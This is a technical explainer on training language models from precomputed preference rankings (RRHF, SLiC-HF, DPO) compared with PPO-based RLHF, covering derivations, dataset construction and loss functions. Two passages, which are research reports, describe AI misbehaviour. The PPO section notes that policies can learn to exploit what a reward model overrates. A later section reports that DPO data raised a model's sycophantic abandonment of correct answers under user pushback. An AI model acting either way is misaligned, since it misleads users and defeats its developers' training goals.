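# Training language models on precomputed preference rankings, compared with reward-model RLHF

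## Two ways to train on preferences

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of several responses is better. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. It suits tasks where nobody can write a test for the right answer, such as summarizing a text, giving advice or writing a letter in the right tone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists preference training as one of three kinds of post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

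Developers can train a language model on preference judgments in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which gives any single response a score. The language model then keeps producing new responses and learning from their scores, which is called online training. In offline training, developers instead rank a fixed set of responses before training starts and fit the language model to that precomputed ranking, much as they would fit it to any other dataset.

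### From comparisons to scores

Both routes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue training the pretrained model on prompts paired with good example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, 33,000 for collecting comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote the example responses and made the comparisons. This recipe produced the InstructGPT models, and most later descriptions of RLHF follow it.

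The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Because the policy writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a label saying which is better. Labellers can also rank longer lists. Ouyang's team showed them between four and nine responses at once, and since K ranked responses contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, one ranking of nine yields 36. The labels are noisy: the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A useful model of preferences therefore has to predict how often people will choose a response, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x,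 y) and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The predicted share of judgments favouring y₁ is 50 percent when the gap is zero, 73 percent when it is 1, and 95 percent when it is 3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a judge perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. The formula holds exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

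Any method built on this model shares its limits. Only the differences between scores affect its predictions, so adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a response is good in absolute terms. Because each response gets a single score, the model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

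To obtain a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and fit it to the preference pairs. The training loss follows directly from Bradley-Terry. Write y_w for the response that people preferred and y_l for the other. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label people actually chose:

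loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Fitting a reward model is thus ordinary two-way classification, but it overfits easily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, a single pass caused overfitting because each response appeared in up to K − 1 pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting and meant the reward model had to process each response only once.

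### One step of PPO

With a reward model in hand, the online route tries to maximise the average score of the policy's responses, minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because generating text means choosing discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, so they use reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). One step of PPO runs as follows.

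1. The policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and returns one score, which the training code credits to the last token.
3. The reference model computes the probability of the same tokens. At every token the code subtracts β(log π − log π_ref) from the reward, so a token that the policy now favours more than the SFT model did carries a cost.
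4. The value model, also called the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that did follow and the prediction is the token's advantage. A positive advantage means that things went better than expected from that point. (Practical systems blend predictions over several tokens to reduce noise.)
5. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It also moves the value model's predictions towards the rewards that actually followed.

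"Proximal" refers to a limit on the last of these operations. PPO tracks the ratio of a token's probability under the updated policy to its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε for one with a negative advantage, the token stops contributing to the update. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set ε to 0.2 for the PPO runs in *RRHF*. According to Lambert, one to four gradient steps on a batch are common before sampling a new one.

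Four models take part in each step, each with its own job:

| Model | Usual starting point | Job | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Produces the responses; the model that developers want in the end | Yes |
| Reward model | SFT model, then training on preference pairs | Scores each finished response | No |
| Reference model | SFT model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
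| Value model | Reward model | Predicts the reward to come from a partial response | Yes |

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) drops the value model by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing each one's reward with the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples several responses per prompt, but it subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

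With either change, the policy still has to generate new responses and the reward model still has to score them before the next update. Offline training removes this loop by using rankings computed in advance.

### Ranking first, training afterwards

The offline approach does all sampling and judging before training. Developers collect or sample responses, have people or a model rank them once, and store the result. Training then looks like supervised learning. The code loads a prompt with its ranked responses, computes the log-probability that the policy gives each one, and applies a loss that falls as the policy gives better responses more probability relative to worse ones. Training needs no value model, because each response is compared with the others for the same prompt.

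Three methods from the spring of 2023 established the approach. In RRHF (April 2023), Yuan and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt from the starting model and added the two that came with their dataset, a public collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to rank the six responses, then trained the policy on the ranked responses for three passes. They report that the training code needed only 30 more lines than ordinary SFT code.

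In *SLiC-HF*, released in May 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post from the SFT model and ran a knockout tournament among them. A ranking model, which takes two responses together as input and picks the better one, decided each match. Each tournament had seven matches, and each match supplied one preference pair for training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared in the same month. In its basic form, people choose the better of two responses sampled from the reference model for each prompt. The policy is then trained on their choices with a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the same penalised objective that PPO maximises.

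DPO is the method in this family that became widely used. Lambert's web chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes SLiC-HF as the first modern method of the family, though it never caught on. DPO had a slow start while people worked out which data to use and discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. It became widely known in October 2023 through the Zephyr-β model, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant of it.

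### Whether a reward model exists, and when it runs

The offline route's pipeline contains a reward or ranking model, but the training loop doesn't call one while the policy is changing. People often describe this route as training "without a reward model", which is true only of the training loop.

SLiC-HF illustrates the difference well because it has two versions. The direct version uses no ranking or reward model and trains the policy on 64,000 human judgments, which an earlier project had gathered on summaries written by several other models. The sample-and-rank version trains a ranking model (or a reward model) on the same judgments and uses it to order new samples from the SFT model before the policy's training starts, after which it is no longer needed. Both versions are offline. With the direct version, the developer doesn't have to train a separate model, but Zhao and colleagues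 point out that the human-labelled summaries may be quite unlike anything the SFT model would write.

DPO divides in the same way. On pairs labelled by people, it needs no separate model to judge responses. But according to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain synthetic preferences, produced by a strong language model that compared or rated other models' outputs. This judge doesn't run during the policy's training, but it still shapes the policy through the dataset, which contains the judge's known biases, such as favoring long answers, along with its good judgments.

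DPO trains no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues show that the policy itself acts as one. β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability behaves like a Bradley-Terry score.

Although PPO is an online method, people finish their comparisons before it begins in ordinary RLHF, as they do before training on precomputed rankings. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model, but most of their comparison data came from SFT models. During PPO, the reward model scores newly generated responses in place of people. If a reward model is instead used to rank responses before training, its errors produce some wrong labels, which a developer can look for in advance. In the PPO loop, the policy can learn to produce more of the kind of response that the reward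 model overrates, which is one reason for the KL penalty.

### From offline to on-policy

Offline and online describe whether the training data stay fixed, while on-policy and off-policy describe which model generated the responses. On-policy data come from the current policy, and off-policy data come from an older version of it or from another model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, stress that the two distinctions are related but not identical. For example, samples from the SFT model are on-policy at the first update, because the policy is still the SFT model. They become a little more off-policy with every later update, although the dataset has not changed.

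It helps to place the methods on a line according to how closely the training responses keep up with the policy:

| Position | Who writes the responses | When the judging happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, borrowed responses | Other models or people | Once, before training | SLiC-HF direct; DPO on public datasets |
| Offline, own responses | Mainly the SFT model | Once, before training | SLiC-HF sample-and-rank; RRHF; basic DPO |
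| Iterative training | The latest policy, at the start of each round | Between rounds | Repeated rounds of RRHF or DPO |
| Asynchronous RLHF | A slightly older copy of the policy | Alongside training | PPO or GRPO with generation and updates running at the same time |
| On-policy | The current policy | At every step | PPO, RLOO and GRPO in their synchronous form |

Yuan and colleagues tested three of these settings with the same loss. In the fixed setting, they sampled responses once from the starting model. In the iterative setting, they resampled from the newly trained policy after every three passes over the data. In the online setting, they sampled throughout training and refreshed the sampling model every k updates. Setting k to 1 means the responses always come from the current policy, while raising it to the length of the whole run makes the method offline.

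The choice of loss is therefore separate from the position on the line. Online DPO, for example, applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that are sampled from the current policy and judged during training. PPO is seldom exactly on-policy. After the first gradient step on a batch, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the responses, and the probability ratio in PPO's objective corrects for this. Lambert adds that requiring exactly on-policy data slows training substantially, and that perfect synchronisation between the sampling and training systems is technically impossible. In practice, "online" samples can be anywhere from one to many updates old.

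## Building the ranked dataset before training

An offline run can learn only from the responses in its dataset and their ranking, so developers make many of the decisions that determine its quality before training starts. They must choose who or what writes the responses, who ranks them, and which ranked responses to pair. Practitioners call the higher-ranked response in a pair "chosen" and the other "rejected".

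### Human pairs or new samples

Reusing a dataset that people have already labelled, as SLiC-HF's direct version does, requires the fewest resources. To train on responses closer to the policy's own, a developer can sample new candidates from the SFT model and rank those, which also requires a trained ranker and a round of generation.

In SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank version, the ranking model reads a post followed by summary A and summary B, and learns to output the letter of the better one. Its training examples show the better summary in both positions. Zhao and colleagues sampled the eight candidates for each knockout tournament at temperature 0.7, limiting the choice to the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. (A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier still.)

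With four candidates, the tournament needs three calls to the ranking model. Suppose the model ranks c₁ above c₂ and c₄ above c₃, and then c₁ above c₄ in the final. The dataset gains the pairs (c₁, c₂), (c₄, c₃) and (c₁, c₄), with the chosen response first. Every candidate except the champion loses exactly once, so m candidates need m − 1 calls and yield m − 1 pairs. Eight candidates therefore need seven calls, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. But the tournament doesn't produce a full ranking. c₂ and c₃ are never compared, and c₂ may be better than c₄ even though it lost to c₁ in the first round. The tournament also records only which response won each match, whereas some later methods, such as DP3O, use the ranker's probability as a soft label.

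Zhao and colleagues also tried a pointwise reward model, which takes one summary and outputs "Good" or "Bad", with the probability of "Good" used as the score. On human judgments held back from training, the ranking model picked the preferred summary 73.23 percent of the time and the reward model 71.34 percent. The ranking model's task matches the data because the human raters had compared summaries side by side. Turning those comparisons into single scores adds some noise. Both models had 11 billion parameters, compared with 770 million for the policy, and smaller ranking and reward models did not train reliably.

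The 2023 ablations compared several ways to use the same human judgments. The win rate here is the share of posts for which the ranking model placed the policy's summary above the dataset's reference summary.

| Training after SFT | Win rate against references |
|---|---|
| None | 44.96% |
| Fine-tuning on the summaries that people preferred | 51.65% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, picked by the ranking model | 65.43% |
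| SLiC-HF on human pairs directly | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF on samples ranked by the reward model | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF on samples ranked by the ranking model | 86.21% |

The largest difference is between fine-tuning on the best sample (65.43 percent) and training on pairs from the same kind of samples (86.21 percent). The losing summaries evidently contain information that a model doesn't get from imitating only the winners.

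The smaller differences are less reliable because Zhao and colleagues scored these results with the same ranking model they had used to label the data for the best of them. They also used it to pick a good checkpoint from the run on human pairs, where summaries kept growing longer. Human raters saw four summaries for each of 100 posts and chose the sample-and-rank policy's summary 73 percent of the time, the reference 13 percent, and the SFT model and the model fine-tuned on best samples 5 percent each. These ratings confirm the large difference, but they did not include summaries from the run on human pairs.

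Sampling 64 summaries per post instead of eight raised the win rate only from 86.21 to 86.41 percent, while moving to an 11-billion-parameter policy raised it to 96.10 percent.

### Responses from several sources

RRHF accepts responses from any source, so the same ranked list can include responses from the policy, a stronger model and a human writer. Yuan and colleagues studied how the choice of sources affects the result. They started from three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, without instruction training; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and Alpaca-sft, a version of Alpaca fine-tuned further on the preferred responses in their dialogue dataset.

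When they trained only on the two responses that came with each prompt in the dataset, all three models ended with the same average reward, −1.31. (Higher is better, and only differences matter.) The models diverged once their own samples entered the lists:

| Starting model | Responses in the training lists | Mean reward of all responses | Mean reward of the best per prompt | Reward of the trained policy |
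|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| LLaMA | Own samples and dataset | −2.18 | −1.27 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca-sft | Own samples and dataset | −1.49 | −1.11 | −1.19 |
| Alpaca | Own samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Alpaca | Own samples and dataset | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |

In every row, the trained policy scores within 0.08 of the best response in its lists, however bad the others were. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling, meaning that it trains the policy to give, in one attempt, an answer about as good as the best of the n it saw. RRHF's loss includes ordinary fine-tuning on the top-ranked response, which makes this result less surprising. The gap grows when the policy resamples over repeated rounds; in the third round, the best responses averaged −0.65 and the policy scored −0.94. The same reward model ranked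 the lists and scored the results, so the table measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences.

For a model called Wombat, Yuan and colleagues used a mix of stronger sources. They collected answers to the same prompts from ChatGPT, LLaMA, Alpaca and an older OpenAI model, then had ChatGPT score the answers. On 80 test questions, Wombat beat an Alpaca model fine-tuned only on ChatGPT's answers by 612 points to 574, but lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669.

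### How far apart a pair should be

As public reward models improved, it became common to sample five responses per prompt, score them, and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sampling more responses. They trained four Llama and Mistral models with DPO and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 did not steadily improve the score and often lowered it.

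To find better pairs, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for each prompt. They then picked the responses closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest and the highest. These seven points allow 21 pairings, so they trained 84 policies from four starting models. Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18 percent, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Pairs that were too close did much worse, with μ + 2σ over μ + σ giving 34.63 percent.

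Xiao and colleagues tracked training loss on six datasets. Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest loss but not the best policy, which they take as a sign of overfitting. A plausible reason is that the worst of 200 responses is so easy to recognise that the model learns little about good answers by rejecting it.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all n samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With 400 samples, this rule scored 49.1 percent, while pairing the best with the worst of all 400 scored 42.0 percent. They use the worst of five to approximate μ − 2σ, although in a normal distribution it lies on average only about 1.2σ below the mean. The extra samples added little, since an earlier published DPO run on the same model had scored 48.2 percent with five samples per prompt. Together with SLiC-HF's small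 gain from 64 candidates, this suggests that most developers can stop at five to eight samples per prompt.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

A wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses often comes with a better chosen response, so it is hard to tell which of the two helps. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the two effects separately in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used a reward model to score the responses to each prompt. When they improved the chosen responses and held the average gap roughly constant, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. Widening the gap with identical chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

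They explain the asymmetry with a formula. Suppose that the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones, independently, from π_l. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio between them is 1 everywhere and the policy doesn't change, so they must differ for training to have an effect. But two sets of rejected responses may differ mainly in texts that are very unlikely under π_w, the distribution of chosen responses. Replacing one set with the other then hardly changes the ratio for responses that are likely under π_w.

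*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) asks which rejected responses would be ideal if the chosen ones were samples from the reference model. Setting π_w = π_ref in the formula above and solving for a target policy π* gives an equivalent answer:

π_l(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_ref(y | x) / π*(y | x))^β

With β = 0.1, a response that the target policy makes ten times rarer gets only 1.26 times its usual weight among the ideal rejected responses. In theory, then, rejected responses should look much like ordinary samples. But the formula assumes perfect fitting and a known target, which no developer has, and a finite dataset probably needs more contrast.

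In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) emphasize the difference between the two answers in a preference pair. In a toy experiment, they used a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned from the difference to write more headings, and it wrote far more than either example contained.

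They then applied the idea to Tülu 3, starting from the same SFT model as Pan and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's own preference data, which used responses from much larger models and rankings by GPT-4o. Across 21 datasets built from seven sizes of Qwen, results improved until the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped little once they were about as good as the policy's own.

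Geng and colleagues prove that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in the case of logistic regression, a simple classifier. They represent each model as a direction in a high-dimensional space and measure its accuracy by the cosine of its angle to the perfect classifier. If the better teacher's cosine is α_c and the worse one's is α_r, then the better teacher's unit vector minus the worse one's has a component of α_c − α_r in the direction of the perfect classifier. This is positive however poor both teachers are. Training moves the student along this difference. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in many dimensions these are nearly at right angles to the student's own, so training for the right length of time improves the student's accuracy overall.

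The two findings are consistent if quality matters only up to a threshold. In Geng and colleagues' tests, training on chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the SFT model, improved scores by only 2.1 points, and some of Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses may also have been below the policy's level. The benchmark matters too. On Pan and colleagues' tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, better chosen responses added 0.7 to 3.1 points, much less than on AlpacaEval 2. But the benchmark cannot fully explain the difference, since Geng and colleagues' weak pairs also did well on AlpacaEval 2. It makes sense to first get chosen responses at least as good as the policy's own, and then ensure a clear quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

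Stronger generators can even eliminate the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues found that pairing Qwen 72B with the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than the SFT model. DPO lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, and both may have been better than what the policy could write. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later open model, reports that replacing the generators in an older pipeline with better ones brought no improvement, probably because chosen and rejected responses were now almost equally good. Pairs built to preserve a gap did significantly better.

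The choice of model that writes the rejected responses independently affects how well the trained policy performs. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. The chosen responses were always the same correct solutions by GPT-4o, and every rejected program failed at least one unit test. In all 18 combinations tested, rejects from a smaller model produced a better policy than rejects from the policy itself or from the original model of its size. For a 14B policy, the share of correct programs rose from 59.73 to 63.28 percent when rejects from a 1B Llama model replaced those from a model of the policy's own size. The smaller generators also needed only 0.9 to 50.1 percent as much computation.

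Cai and colleagues attribute the benefit to rejected responses that still look like code and have low probability under the reference model. Using random text of the same length as the rejected responses added little to fine-tuning on the chosen responses, except for the 7B policy, while even scrambled code helped more. To test the effect of probability, they sampled eight wrong programs from one small generator. The policy solved 63.14 percent of the problems when they favoured the less likely programs and 61.88 percent when they favoured the likelier ones. Rejected responses therefore matter more here than in Pan and colleagues' tests, and the more effective ones also take less compute to produce.

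### Labels from a judge or from model size

Ranking by an AI judge can account for a large part of a dataset's cost. Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's annotations of 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3 at about $10,000. Their own method needs no judge because it assumes that the larger model's response in each pair is better. GPT-4o's labels matched this assumption on 80.5 percent of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labels based on model size.

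Ranking responses by model size fails when larger models are not better at the task. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training a stronger policy to prefer responses from the 7B version of ZeroSearch, a family of search models, over those from the 3B version lowered the policy's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark. In the paper's other data, exactly one response matched the known correct answer in roughly one pair in five. Among those pairs, the larger model gave the correct response in 84.5 to 89.1 percent of pairs from agent tasks but in only about two thirds of reasoning pairs.

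A fixed pair of generators also gives the policy a shortcut. If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well. Let p_c and p_r be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have some stylistic feature. Someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy

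1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent, bullet points alone can predict the label 75 percent of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce this figure. When many models can appear on either side of a pair, their differences in style partly cancel out.

In Curci and colleagues' experiments, a 1B OLMo 2 policy gained an average of 4.80 points across four benchmarks when trained on its original dataset, for which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. It lost an average of 0.14 points when trained on datasets that each used a single pair of generators and no judge. Adding generators, still without a judge, recovered some of the difference for most of the policies they tested. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage with the 7B version of OLMo 2, which scored 55.0 when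 trained on responses from a single pair of Qwen models and 54.8 when trained on the judged dataset. The two teams used different generators and policies of different sizes, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the disagreement.

Single-pair datasets can pass on sycophancy as well as style. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3's 7B model, this rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO. Its preference data contain 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B's response chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, another 125,000 pairs of responses from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6 percent.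 Training on the GPT-4.1-judged pairs alone caused less than half of the full dataset's increase.

The generators cause the problem. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. In 15 further runs with other pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained policies. The data look harmless, since Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. To avoid the problem, developers should therefore test the generators for the unwanted habit before using them.

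Olmo 3's developers kept both kinds of pairs because each improved different benchmarks. For a new project, judged responses from several models are the safer default. Labeling pairs by model size takes little extra work and can supplement them where the larger model is known to be better.

### Filtering the pairs

Once the pairs exist, a judge can also select the most useful ones. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 16,500 pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. An AI judge rated each solution on five qualities, including whether it used the facts of the problem, whether its arithmetic was right and whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in one of these ratings worked as well as or better than training on all 16,500. The coherence of the steps was the most reliable quality to select by.

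Selecting pairs by whether their final answers were correct mattered much less. Lee and colleagues trained an 8B policy on four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected solutions. All four raised its mathematics score, from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0. The usual pairing, a correct solution chosen over an incorrect one, did best, but by so little that discarding all other pairs would waste usable data.

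Filtering has limits against traits spread thinly over the dataset. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to sycophantic agreement, but the rate of such agreement hardly changed. Visible biases, such as length, are easier to deal with. *Olmo 3* reports that chosen responses in its unfiltered data were often longer than the rejected ones, and in a fifth of the judged pairs the difference was at least 538 tokens. Before training, a developer can check for this bias by guessing that the longer response in each pair was the chosen one. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the policy can lower its loss by favoring longer answers.

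## Choosing the training loss

Once the ranked dataset is ready, the developer chooses a loss, the formula that turns rankings into weight updates. The common offline losses differ in how they measure the probability of a response and in how large a difference they require between a better response and a worse one. The following pair, taken at some point during training, will serve as an example:

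| Response | Length | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 20 tokens | −40 | −42 |
| Worse | 10 tokens | −38 | −37 |

These are natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7. The policy is still e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to generate the worse response as the better one. The formulas below leave out the prompt, so π(y) stands for π(y | x).

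### SLiC-HF and RRHF

The loss in SLiC-HF has two terms:

loss = max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_target)

The first term is a hinge loss. It decreases linearly as the better response's log-probability rises relative to the worse one's, and stays at zero once the difference is at least δ. Zhao and colleagues set this margin to 1, so the example pair's hinge loss is 1 + 40 − 38 = 3.

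The second term is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with weight λ. It keeps the policy close to the SFT model without a second copy of the weights. The target can be the example response from the SFT data or the policy's own best-ranked sample. Using the best-ranked sample instead of the example response changed the win rate by only about 1 point, so the method also works for prompts without a human-written answer.

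RRHF applies a hinge to every pair in a ranked list. It first divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, n:

a_i = log π(y_i) / n_i

loss = Σ max(0, a_i − a_j) − log π(y_best), where the sum covers all pairs in which y_j ranks above y_i

A list of six responses has 15 such pairs. The loss has no margin and no weight to tune. In the example, the better response has an average log-probability of −40/20 = −2 per token and the worse one −38/10 = −3.8, so the hinge loss is 0. If the better response also tops its list, the cross-entropy term still raises its probability. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists the method as "SFT-like", a label that fits this term.

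### Deriving DPO from the RLHF objective

The derivation of DPO, which Lambert sets out line by line, starts from the penalised objective that PPO maximises.

1. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. For each prompt, the policy should therefore maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Dividing by −β gives an equivalent task, which is to minimise the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(x, y)/β.

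2. Define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by reward:

   π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y

   The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

3. Substituting π\* into the average from step 1 turns it into KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\* itself.

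4. This doesn't yet give a usable method, because nobody can add up the terms of Z(x) for every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

   r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z(x)

5. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, the subtraction removes it:

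   P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π\*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π\*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))

6. Finally, put the policy being trained in place of π\* and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label:

   loss = −log σ(βh), where h = log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward, β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), as the score. Step 2 also shows that when one response's reward is 1 point higher than another's, the best policy multiplies their relative probability by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1, so a small β lets the policy move much further from the reference model.

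In the example, training has raised the better response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the worse one's by 1, so h = 3. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554.

The derivation does not guarantee that DPO and PPO arrive at the same policy, because it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that training reaches the optimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at that optimum, so the policy can drift before reaching it. According to *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025), the derivation also assumes, without stating it, that the dataset covers the responses the learned policy will produce.

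### Why the losses differ on the same pair

SLiC-HF gives the example pair a loss of 3, RRHF gives 0 and DPO gives 0.554. They differ because each loss measures something else.

SLiC-HF compares the total probability of each response. Every additional token lowers the total, which puts longer responses at a disadvantage. Here the better response is longer, and the policy is still more likely to write the worse one, so by this measure the pair is not yet learned. RRHF removes the disadvantage by averaging log-probability over the tokens. The policy gives tokens in the better response a typical probability of 13.5 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in the worse one, so the ranking is already correct and the hinge loss is zero.

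DPO measures the change since the start of training. The better response is now 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the worse one about 0.37 times as likely. Both changes go in the right direction, but the implicit rewards still give the better response only a 57 percent chance of winning. The factor σ(−βh) in DPO's gradient determines how strongly it still trains on this pair. The factor starts at 0.5 for every pair, is 0.43 here, and drops to 0.01 only when h reaches about 46. A hinge loss instead acts at full strength until the pair meets its condition, then stops.

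Each measure has a weakness. SLiC-HF may require a large change just because the better response is long. RRHF may stop correcting a pair while the policy still produces the worse response more often. DPO starts with a loss of 0.693 on every pair, whether or not the SFT model already ranks it correctly. If the SFT model gave the better response a log-probability of −60 and the worse one −30, h would have to exceed 30 before the better response became more likely, and by then the loss would have fallen to 0.05.

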